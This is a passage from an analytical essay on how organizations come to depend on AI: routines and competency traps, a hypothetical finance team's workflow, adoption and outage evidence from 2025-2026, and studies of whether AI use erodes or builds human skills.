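| Homes replaced with compact ones | 28,400 | 75.8 million |
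| Cars replaced with electric ones | 4,700 | 80.0 million |
| Both | 4,400 | 75.8 million |

Changing what cars run on cuts carbon much more than reducing traffic does. Paris shows a similar pattern for air pollution. The regional air monitor Airparif (2025) found that fine particle pollution there fell by 28 percent between 2012 and 2022. Cleaner vehicles accounted for 39 percent of the improvement and lower traffic for 17 percent, although traffic on the main streets fell by more than a third over the same period.

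Almost all the other problems of car dependence remain largely the same when electricity replaces gasoline. People in a suburb of electric cars still spend as many hours in traffic, and a family there still needs two cars. Their trips now depend on electricity, so a long power cut or a jump in electricity prices would affect the same trips that gasoline prices affected in 2026. But electricity can come from many sources, so a blockade of one strait would matter less.

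Electric cars can also make it harder to reduce car dependence. Once cars no longer emit carbon, reformers lose one of their best arguments for allowing apartments near stations, and cheaper driving makes distant houses a better buy.

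## How AI enters an organization's routines, staffing and expectations

An office may find it very hard to work without AI once its staffing, deadlines and the way people pass work to each other have changed to fit the tool, even though it can cancel the subscription in a day and has no roads to rebuild or land to rezone. An organization depends on AI for a task when it can no longer do the task acceptably without AI, or could do so only with losses it can't bear.

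### Where a firm keeps its knowledge

Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, argued that organizations "remember by doing". A firm keeps some of its knowledge of how to do things in manuals and files, and the rest in routines, the repeated, shared ways of getting work done that continue when employees leave.

Each employee learns to respond to certain signals by doing a certain job. The signal may be a half-built car arriving at a workstation, a draft on a desk or the last working day of the month. The finished job then becomes the signal for somebody else. Nobody has to understand the whole process or be able to describe it. The employees hold the knowledge jointly. In Nelson and Winter's example, a hand signal telling a crane operator to lower the hook a little is useless unless the operator also knows it. One person therefore can't easily restore a routine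 that the others have dropped.

The same theory explains why organizations forget. A lathe operator has no reason to remember how to make a part the firm discontinued three years ago. A skill used briefly every year or two gets rusty, and one person's lapse creates a situation that colleagues don't know how to handle. A firm can schedule drills to maintain old skills, but drills cost money and produce nothing to sell, and people practice less well when they know it is only a drill.

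Nelson and Winter also describe a routine as a truce. Managers and staff want different things, but they have settled on a usual workload, deadline and level of complaint. Changing the routine reopens those questions, so both sides often prefer to leave it alone.

The theory best fits organizations that provide the same goods or services for years. Nelson and Winter say that research laboratories and consulting firms "do not fit neatly". The theory should apply well to invoicing, monthly reports and routine code reviews, but poorly to a laboratory that changes its methods every few months.

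Levitt and March (1988) argue in *Organizational Learning* that routines pass on the lessons of experience without the experience itself. For example, a new analyst learns that the AI system writes the first draft of the report, but she may never hear that people used to write it or what they noticed as they did.

### The competency trap

People get faster at whatever they practice. Studies of aircraft production found that the labor cost of the $n$th airframe roughly follows

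$$C_n = C_1 \, n^{-a}$$

where $C_1$ is the cost of the first one and $a$ measures how quickly the workers learn. With $a = 0.32$, each doubling of experience cuts the cost by about 20 percent.

Suppose a team's first report took 40 hours and, with practice, its 75th takes about 10. A new method then takes 25 percent less time at any given level of practice. If the team learns it at the same rate, the first report with the new method takes 30 hours and the second takes 24, so a manager who tries it twice will probably drop it. The team would need about 30 reports to match its old speed, and after that its reports would take less time than before.

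Levitt and March describe a competency trap, in which good results with an inferior method lead people to keep using it, so they never get enough practice with the superior one to make it worthwhile. They mention the gasoline engine as a familiar example. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, similarly argues that getting better at existing procedures makes experimenting with others less attractive.

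The trap weakens when the new method is much better. If the first report with it took 8 hours instead of 30, the team would switch at once, however experienced it was with the old method. Experience with old methods can therefore delay the adoption of AI in tasks where it helps a little, but does little to delay it where AI helps a lot.

Once a team has switched to AI, staff learn which requests work and which errors to look for, but they stop practicing the unaided method. This is a trap in Levitt and March's sense only if the unaided method was better, for instance because writing a report led people to notice problems that they miss when they check a draft. If AI does the job better, the team has made a good choice. It can still become dependent on the tool, which is a risk because it may lose access or face a higher price long after making that choice.

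### One report, four steps

In a hypothetical example, a finance team writes 12 reports a month, one for each division of a company. Each report takes 10 hours. Four analysts share the work and have five working days to finish it, along with other duties.

At first, AI help is optional. Two of the analysts use a chatbot to draft the commentary, and the average time per report falls to 7 hours. Going back would add 36 hours of work a month, spread over four people who all still know how to do it.

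Next, the company redesigns the workflow. An AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, pulls the figures from the accounts and writes the whole draft. The analysts check it, which takes 3 hours. Nobody updates the old spreadsheets any more, so going back would mean repairing them. That might take a few weeks, but it would only need doing once, and the four analysts still have the time.

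Then managers notice that the team has time to spare. Two analysts move to other work or leave, and the company does not replace them. Department heads, who like the reports, ask for four more a month and want every report by the third working day. The 16 reports take 3 hours each, or 48 hours in total, which two people can just manage in three days.

Finally, the two remaining analysts leave, and the company hires two people who have only checked AI drafts. Suppose that without AI they would take as long as a team on its tenth report, or about 19 hours based on the learning curve.

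| Step | Reports a month | Working days allowed | Analysts on the team | Analysts needed to do it without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Optional help | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Redesigned workflow | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Fewer staff, shorter deadline | 16 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| No one assigned to do it unaided | 16 | 3 | 2 | 13 |

Going back becomes hard at the third step, when the company changes staffing and deadlines. Before then, the team could go back by working harder for a while. Afterward, the company has to hire people or tell department heads that they will get fewer reports and get them later, which breaks the truce. After the last step, going back also takes longer, and the company can't quickly shorten the delay by spending more, because the new staff have to learn the work from someone and the people who knew it have left.

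None of this requires anyone to decide to depend on AI. The third step, in particular, looks like ordinary good management.

A company can sometimes go back even after the third step. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that cost cutting had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting human agents again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew a plan to cut 45 jobs after a new voice bot failed to reduce the work as expected. Both firms could reverse course within about a year because many people outside them still knew how to answer customers' calls. If a whole industry had stopped doing a task without AI, a firm that wanted to go back would have no experienced workers to hire.

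### How far firms have gone

Most organizations were still in the early stages of adopting AI in 2025. Gallup found that 45 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 10 percent used it every day. In the Census Bureau's business survey, about 9 percent of firms were using AI to produce goods or services in the second quarter. In McKinsey's *The State of AI* (2025), based on a survey from the previous summer, 21 percent of respondents whose organizations used generative AI said those organizations had fundamentally redesigned at least some workflows.

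Use has since grown quickly and spread well beyond programmers. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that between February and mid-2026, weekly users of Codex, its agent for coding and other office work, grew 108-fold in business customers' legal departments, 41-fold in sales and 5-fold in engineering. The legal figure must have started from a very small base, so it shows how fast agents are reaching new departments but not how many lawyers rely on them. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026 more than 70 percent of users gave Codex a task that would take a person over an hour.

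OpenAI itself is much further along. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that, by one measure, 99.8 percent of the text that AI systems generated for OpenAI's employees came from Codex rather than ChatGPT. This exaggerates agents' share of the work, because they produce far more text per task than a chatbot does. The study behind these figures found that, for the heaviest users, the tool was "more like a workflow system" than an assistant, as quoted in Virtualization Review (2026).

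In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often its agents finished research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rate doubled in seven months for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

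These rates put OpenAI mostly at the second step. It has reorganized work around agents, but on more than half of the tasks in both bands, the agent either failed or needed someone who knows how to do the work to step in. An organization whose agents succeed 25 percent of the time can't yet stop assigning people to the task. At 79 percent, it would be much more tempted to stop, but the remaining fifth of cases may be the hard ones.

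Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that some OpenAI teams stopped holding office hours, when colleagues could come with questions, because agents now answer the questions. In Nelson and Winter's account, conversations like these are part of how people learn who knows what and what a colleague means by a word. A team could restart office hours next week, but it may notice the loss only when it needs an answer the agent doesn't have.

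Spending is another sign of this reliance. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, or about $550,000 over a year of 230 working days. The heaviest users used as much as $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). OpenAI pays much less than list price for its own models, but another company that organized its research this way would depend on the price as well as the service.

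OpenAI is a poor guide to the typical firm because its staff know the models unusually well and can use them almost without limit. It is also a research laboratory, a kind of organization that Nelson and Winter thought their theory fit badly. Its methods change so often that a workflow may not last long enough to become entrenched. A bank or an insurer would use the same tools for more repetitive work, and so might get locked in sooner and at a lower level of use.

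### When using AI stops being optional

Some employers now require staff to use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told employees that using AI was now a basic expectation and that performance reviews would include questions about it. Teams that wanted more staff would first have to show why AI couldn't do the job. That June, according to Business Insider, a Microsoft executive told managers that AI use was "no longer optional" and should count when they evaluated people. Meta told staff that their results with AI would be a core part of reviews from 2026.

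Shopify's staffing rule matters most for dependence because it ties the first step directly to the third. A team that loses a person has to justify a replacement, and wanting to stay able to do the work without AI is unlikely to be accepted as a reason. Under the review rules, an analyst who writes one report a month without AI to stay in practice would hurt her own rating.

These are technology companies, and some sell AI, so they have reasons to go further and to say so publicly. Rules based on how often people use AI also encourage pointless use, so the usage figures probably overstate how much of the work depends on AI.

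Expectations can rise without any rule requiring it. Levitt and March note that organizations usually base targets on a kind of moving average of their own past results or on the results of other firms. Suppose that AI doubles a team's output from 100 units to 200, and that managers move the target halfway toward actual output each quarter. The target rises from 100 to 150, then 175, then about 188, and reaches about 194 after a year. If the team then lost its AI tools and went back to 100 units, it would miss its target by almost half, even though it was producing as much as it ever had without AI.

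A single fast result can shorten later deadlines. OpenAI reports that engineers at the airline Virgin Atlantic use Codex to rework old code in 30 minutes instead of two weeks. A manager who has seen that is unlikely to schedule two weeks for the next such job.

Cornelia Walther, a visiting scholar at Wharton, calls this pattern the "AI efficiency trap". In her account, employees try AI and save time, managers respond by asking for more, employees delegate harder tasks to keep up, and the higher output becomes the baseline without any added staff. Each company's gains also raise the standard for its competitors, so one firm can't easily stop alone. Her article is an argument rather than a study, and her last stage, in which workers become psychologically dependent on AI, goes further than her evidence.

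Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, provide better evidence for the middle of the sequence. They spent eight months studying an American technology company with about 200 employees. In *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), they report that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into more of the day, often without being asked. The company had not required employees to use AI. OpenAI also found that its own staff used Codex for tasks outside their job descriptions.

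One company of 200 people can't show how common this is, and a large Danish study points to smaller changes. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots were likely to affect. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time on average, or a little over an hour a week, which is unlikely to lead managers to cut staff. The survey data come from 2023 and 2024, when most people were using chatbots for occasional help, so they cover the first step and provide little evidence about agents that take over a whole workflow.

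### Fewer beginners

A company can reach the third step without dismissing anyone, just by no longer hiring juniors. Their work, such as first drafts, simple code and routine checks, is often the easiest to hand to AI.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records covering millions of American workers. From late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to mid-2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The decline was concentrated in jobs where AI mostly replaces a person's work rather than assisting it.

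Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used résumés and job postings from about 285,000 American companies to compare firms that adopted generative AI with other firms. They counted a company as an adopter if it advertised for people to bring generative AI into its operations. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. Most of the fall came from slower hiring, with little sign of extra dismissals.

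Humlum and Vestergaard linked survey responses to Danish tax and employment records and ruled out average changes of more than 1 percent in earnings or hours two years after chatbots arrived. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale reported that the mix of occupations in the United States was not changing much faster than it had after earlier technologies such as the internet.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A firm that hires three graduates instead of four hardly affects the earnings of its existing employees, and young workers in exposed jobs are too small a group to shift the national mix of occupations. Denmark may also be different.

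AI probably explains part of the American decline, but how much is uncertain. The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Both would have reduced junior hiring in software at about the same time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare workers of different ages and occupations within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that affects the firm as a whole, and the pattern remains when they leave out technology companies. But when money is tight, a firm may well cut its junior programmers before its junior salespeople, and their method can't fully exclude that. All these data end by 2025, before most of the growth in agents.

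A drop in junior hiring takes years to affect the supply of experts. Suppose a profession has 100 senior people, 4 of them retire each year, and training a junior takes five years. If half of all juniors leave the profession before becoming senior, firms have to hire 8 a year to keep the number of seniors constant. If they cut hiring to 6 a year, the number of seniors stays at 100 for five years, because the people who will become senior in that time are already in training. After that, only 3 juniors become senior each year while 4 seniors retire, so fifteen years after the cut the profession has 90 seniors.

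Firms can't fix a shortage of senior staff quickly, since a junior hired today won't be senior for five years. Each firm also has a reason to leave the training to others, because it pays juniors through the years when they are slow, and a competitor can then hire them. Juniors' simple work used to pay for their training, but it no longer does when AI does that work.

The effect of ten missing experts depends on how many the profession still needs. If AI improves fast enough to reduce the need for seniors by 1 percent a year, there is no shortage. That is a serious possibility, given how quickly OpenAI's success rates rose in 2026. The risk is greatest if AI does junior work well but senior work badly for ten years or more. Juniors who do get hired may learn less if AI does most of their tasks, or learn faster if it teaches them well. Trials of how people's skills change with AI are only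 beginning to separate those effects.

### Three hours without ChatGPT, Claude and Grok

On Thursday, September 3, 2026, three of the most widely used AI services failed at about the same time. Walker's *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) noted that single outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to fail together. The times below are Pacific, three hours behind New York. They combine Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Anthropic's status-page log in Cornelißen's *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (2026), and user reports in Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026).

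| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6:26 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure problem |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | About 6:45 a.m. | Some services were down for about 3.5 hours | An outage at its computing center in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 7:43 a.m. | First fix at 8:17 a.m., with more errors until about 9:55 a.m. | A routing error |

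The outage therefore covered most of a working morning in New York. Nobody has confirmed a common cause, although SpaceXAI said the Memphis failure affected other companies that use its computers. The outage was also partial. The AI Downside's blog post *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026) says that Claude's Sonnet model kept working and many open sessions survived. Google reported no outage of its Gemini models, though some users complained about them.

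Programmers complained the most. *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* (Lyon, 2026) quotes one user who said that Gemini 3.8 Flash was the only coding model left. Monitor, a Slovenian computing magazine, wrote that programmers have to write code themselves again when Claude goes down, and that Slovenians could no longer proofread texts with ChatGPT. *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok Are Down for Thousands of Users* (Miller, 2026) quotes another user who thought the panic showed how far people had stopped using their own brains.

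Monitor also observed, with some irony, that the world had not stopped. Most work evidently went on, since the reported trouble was with chatbots and coding tools, not closed banks or grounded flights. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT from the United States. That is a tiny fraction of its users, but complaints undercount disruption because most people who can't reach a service just try again later. No one appears to have measured how much work firms finished that morning compared with a normal Thursday.

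Cornelißen, who writes for German software professionals, separates work that stops in an outage from work that merely becomes less pleasant. Staff can carry on when a ticketing system fails and enter the tickets afterward, but part of the work stops when a team loses a service it has built its workflow around. The usual backup plan, a second AI provider, was little help on September 3. He recommends a fallback that staff have tried at least once and that runs on separate infrastructure, ideally a model on the company's own hardware. This would protect a firm against an outage, but the work would still depend on AI unless the firm had people who could still do the task without it.

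A three-hour outage doesn't show much about a longer loss. The finance team in the example could lose its AI agent on the 20th of the month and hardly notice. Losing it on the morning of the third working day would make the reports half a day late, which the department heads would probably forgive. If the agent were gone for a month, two people would be left with the work of seven. In a short outage, people can wait, and they know the service will come back. The London Tube strike forced commuters to find other routes because they had to be at work that morning, whereas most people who lost Claude could do something else until lunch.

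### Longer interruptions

A few researchers have used outages to measure how much people rely on AI. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2024) found that trading volume in American stocks fell when ChatGPT was down. Some investors evidently used it to decide on trades and waited until it came back. The outages lasted hours, so this evidence has the same limit as the evidence from September 3.

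At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries who posted code on GitHub, a site for sharing and storing software. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also used tools that disguise a user's location more often, so part of the recovery came from people who regained access to ChatGPT.

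The same researchers then collected data on more than 36,000 programmers and got different results. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), they report that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. Beginners may have been spending a lot of time on bad suggestions from the 2023 version of ChatGPT. But an estimate that changes this much when the sample grows deserves little weight.

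Both studies describe programmers at the first step, who could fall back on methods they had used a few months earlier. A team that lost its AI tools for several weeks after cutting staff and shortening deadlines would be a more informative case. Firms could measure their own dependence at modest cost by having a team produce one month's reports without AI and counting the hours.

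## What happens to skills when AI does the work

Suppose three analysts on a finance team can't write the monthly report without AI. The first wrote it for ten years but is out of practice, so she has lost a skill. The second joined last year, has only ever checked AI drafts, and never acquired the skill. The third gave up writing reports and became very good at finding errors in the accounts, so he has traded one skill for another. Deskilling covers the first two cases, but not a trade for a skill of similar value.

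The three analysts need different remedies. People usually relearn an old skill faster than they first learned it, so a few weeks of practice might be enough for the analyst who used to write the report. The new colleague needs full training from someone who still knows the work. The analyst who checks the accounts may have no reason to go back to writing the report.

### Testing people without the tool

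A good report written with AI doesn't show what has happened to the analyst's skills, because it reflects the analyst and the tool together. To find out, researchers have to test the analyst without the tool and make the right comparison.

| Outcome | Whom to test | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill | People who already have it | Unaided work before AI and after months of using it, alongside similar people who never got AI |
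| Never acquiring it | Beginners | Unaided work by those who learned with AI and those who learned without it, some time after the training |
| Exchanging it | People whose job has changed | Unaided work on both the old and the new skill, and what each is worth to the employer |

Chance should decide who gets AI, because self-selection can distort these comparisons just as it does comparisons between neighborhoods.

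It is also hard to stop people from using AI in a test meant to exclude it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports pilot studies in which 35 percent of participants told to work without AI used it anyway. After a stern warning, about 25 percent still did. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform where they could record participants' screens. Online experiments without such monitoring may underestimate AI's effect, because some people in the group without AI used it.

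Companies have plenty of data on AI use, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that it mostly shows people using skills they already have, and that controlled studies can measure new skills forming, but only on a small scale.

### Beginners who practice with AI

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school math students in Turkey. Some students had ordinary classroom practice, some used an open chatbot that would simply give the answer, and some used a guided version that gave hints designed by teachers. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that scores on the practice problems were 48 percent higher with the open chatbot and 127 percent higher with the guided one than with ordinary practice.

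Then the students took an exam without AI. Those who had used the open chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practiced without AI. Students who had used the guided version avoided this loss, but they did no better than the group without AI, despite scoring much higher in practice. Practice scores were therefore a poor measure of learning with either tool.

In a study from a research program at the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin tested programmers learning on the job. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. All 52 then took a quiz without AI.

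The developers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The paper reports this as a 17 percent difference, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15 percent. The developers with AI also weren't significantly faster, because some spent up to 11 minutes working out what to ask it. The largest gap was in debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. Developers without AI had more practice at this because they made a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI.

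This is good evidence that AI can slow learning in the first hour, but each group had only 26 people and the quiz came straight afterward. The developers also had less reason to learn Trio than they would have had if their jobs required it. The assistant was a chatbot, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents, which need even less human participation, to have a larger effect.

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues describe a trial with 986 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, most of whom could not code. One group received training in ChatGPT and used it for data science tasks. The other received training in ordinary resources such as Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. But the abstract gives the sample as 573, and the task scores come from the 487 who submitted work.

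Wiles and colleagues found that consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on prediction than consultants without it. They found no evidence that the ChatGPT group did better when both groups later answered technical questions without the tool. They compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while it is on.

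The trial shows that people's work can improve a lot without any visible improvement in what they know. The consultants didn't lose a skill, since most had never had it, and the trial doesn't show that ChatGPT made them learn less than they would have otherwise. About half of the participants submitted nothing, so the exact size of the gains is less certain.

### Students who learned more

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that using AI produced a learning gain that lasted after students no longer had the tool. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Proctors monitored all the sessions, some of which allowed any AI tool and others only resources such as Google and Wikipedia.

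Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56 percent, on a five-question test taken without help right after the session. A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead on ten new questions. These gains are modest in absolute terms, about a third of a question on the first test and half a question on the second. The essays they wrote without help a week later were also clearer and more relevant.

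Both this experiment and the Turkish one used a chatbot that would do the work on request. Their results may differ because the students had to learn different things. Students learn math by solving problems, so a student who copies the answer misses the practice. But a student can learn what carbon capture is by reading a good explanation from a chatbot. The Middlebury students with AI spent 12 percent less time writing and 10 percent more time reading and searching.

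Contractor and Reyes compare their results with 22 others from 13 randomized experiments and report an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations, which would move the middle student in a class of 100 up about 7 places. The results vary widely. The Turkish students with the open chatbot scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on their exam, whereas an AI tutor tied to a course textbook raised exam results by 0.34. Some of these experiments tested specially designed tutors, so the average is weak evidence of what happens when people simply use a chatbot at work.

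### Customer-service staff who kept their gains

A study of customer support found lasting gains in an ordinary workplace. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 support agents while their employer gradually introduced a tool that suggested replies during chats. Agents with the tool resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour, and less experienced agents improved the most.

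The researchers found that when the AI tool went down, agents who had used it for some time still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. The agents seem to have learned what a good reply looks like and kept writing such replies themselves.

This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial because the employer decided which teams got the tool first and the outages were short. But the agents were doing their real jobs for months, while the developers and consultants faced unfamiliar tasks for an hour or two. The agents also still had to read each suggestion, decide whether it fitted the customer's problem and deal with the response. If a suggestion was bad, the customer would usually make that clear within a minute.

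### Ten minutes of help

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested 1,222 adults on basic skills that most people already have. Participants worked through a set of problems in about ten minutes, some with an AI assistant that already had the solutions. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. They could skip any problem.

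| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but anyone with AI could pass by copying answers. They dropped 43 of 163 people from the group without AI and only 6 of 191 from the group with it, so more people who were bad at fractions stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on a test taken before the practice, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping there could be due to chance.

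Ten minutes of using AI can hardly make an adult forget fractions, so the results probably reflect less effort and a little missed practice. Participants' pay didn't depend on right answers, so those who had been getting answers from AI had little reason to start working problems out themselves. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes their own work feel slow. They tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would last a few hours or build up over years of daily use.

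### Professionals with years of practice

Liu and colleagues cite a Polish colonoscopy study as part of the earlier evidence of deskilling, which they describe as largely correlational. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centers that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. Doctors then used it in some examinations but not in others.

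The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before doctors began using AI with those from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. All 19 doctors were experienced, having each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study is observational and compares different patients at different times, with no group of doctors who never got AI. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but other things also changed. For example, the centers performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, up from 795 in the earlier one, so doctors may have been more tired or rushed.

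Another reason for doubt is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, which is still lower than their unaided rate before AI. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, or if busier doctors missed more of them, both the aided and unaided rates would fall. The three-point gap between those rates in the later period could then be the software's ordinary benefit. Deskilling remains a plausible and worrying explanation, but the study can't separate it from these others.

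The economist David Autor and six Google researchers ran a randomized trial with 133 patent lawyers from 11 American firms (*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026). They gave 90 of the lawyers an AI drafting tool for three months, while the other 43 worked without it. Patent attorneys who didn't know who had used AI graded the work.

Lawyers who used AI wrote better drafts than those who didn't, by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. All the lawyers then corrected a badly flawed patent application without AI. Those with at least seven years' experience did 0.45 standard deviations better if they had used AI for the previous three months. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* notes that more of them scored high and more scored low. In Lichtenberg (2026),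 *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*, Autor calls AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer".

The finding about senior lawyers points the opposite way from the Polish one. Three months with AI seems to have made them better at working without it. They may have learned from reviewing so many AI drafts, which is close to what the test asked them to do.

The finding about juniors is much less certain. Park's *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a detailed summary on a Korean programmers' forum, reports that 91 lawyers completed the unaided task. Only 24 were juniors, and 7 of those had worked without AI. Comparing the other 17 with these 7 gives a margin of error of roughly ±0.9 standard deviations, so the trial could have missed a gain as large as the seniors' or a considerable loss. By the same rough method, the margin for the 67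 seniors is about ±0.5, though the paper's own analysis may be more precise. The difference between juniors and seniors is a reasonable hypothesis that needs a larger trial.

Google paid for the study and supplied the tool, and the firms do patent work for Google. However, the result for juniors does not make the tool look good.

### Exchanging one skill for another

Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Expertise*, argue that automation can raise or lower the skill a job requires, depending on which tasks it removes. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both lost routine tasks to computers. The work left to accounting clerks was mostly harder than before, so their wages rose and fewer people could do the job. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that had required skill, so more people could do the job and their wages fell. Either kind of clerk would do badly at the old tasks today, but that alone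 doesn't show whether automation was good for them.

People who use AI could also lose one skill while improving another. A lawyer who stops writing first drafts and spends the time on strategy has made a good trade if the strategy work improves. Studies of AI have mostly measured the skill people stop practicing, and a decline in that skill doesn't show what replaced it.

The consultants' trial suggests that workers don't automatically gain the skill in managing AI that some people expect them to get in return. The consultants who had worked with ChatGPT were worse than the other group at guessing which problems it could solve, and they overestimated it.

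### Which uses preserve skill

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the developers who had AI and sorted 24 of them by how they used it.

| What the developer did | Developers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Got the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
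| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 developers in the top three rows averaged 69 percent, about the same as those who worked without AI. The other 12 averaged 33 percent. The group in each row is tiny, so the order within each half means little, but the gap between the halves is large.

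People seem to keep their skills when they still do the thinking themselves. Developers who asked AI only about concepts ran into many errors and fixed them on their own. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no difference to quiz scores, so effort helps only if it involves understanding. Asking about concepts took only two and a half minutes longer than having AI write everything, but the difference would be much larger with an agent that finishes the task in seconds.

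Other studies fit this explanation. In the second fractions experiment, people who said they used AI mainly for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems alone, compared with 76 percent for those who used it for hints. At Middlebury, students who used AI for explanations kept their gains a week later, while those who had it write their essays wrote no better once it was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 people on the programming site Codeforces, links practice records that suggest heavy AI use to slower improvement, but not among competitors on the rosters of elite contests, which forbid AI.

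These comparisons share a weakness, which is that people chose how to use the tool. In the fractions experiment, participants who had AI but never used it solved 89 percent of the final problems, compared with 77 percent for those who never had access. Having access to AI without using it wouldn't improve their skills, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The best evidence that the type of use matters comes from Turkey, where the researchers decided who got the open chatbot and who got the one that gave hints.

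Making AI slightly less convenient may also help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a controlled experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked for AI help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once it was no longer available.

### When losing a skill matters

Losing a skill matters when people still need it to check the AI's work, do the work in its place or teach the next generation. Some skills can be lost without harm. Most accountants can no longer add long columns of figures quickly by hand, for example, and their clients are no worse off.

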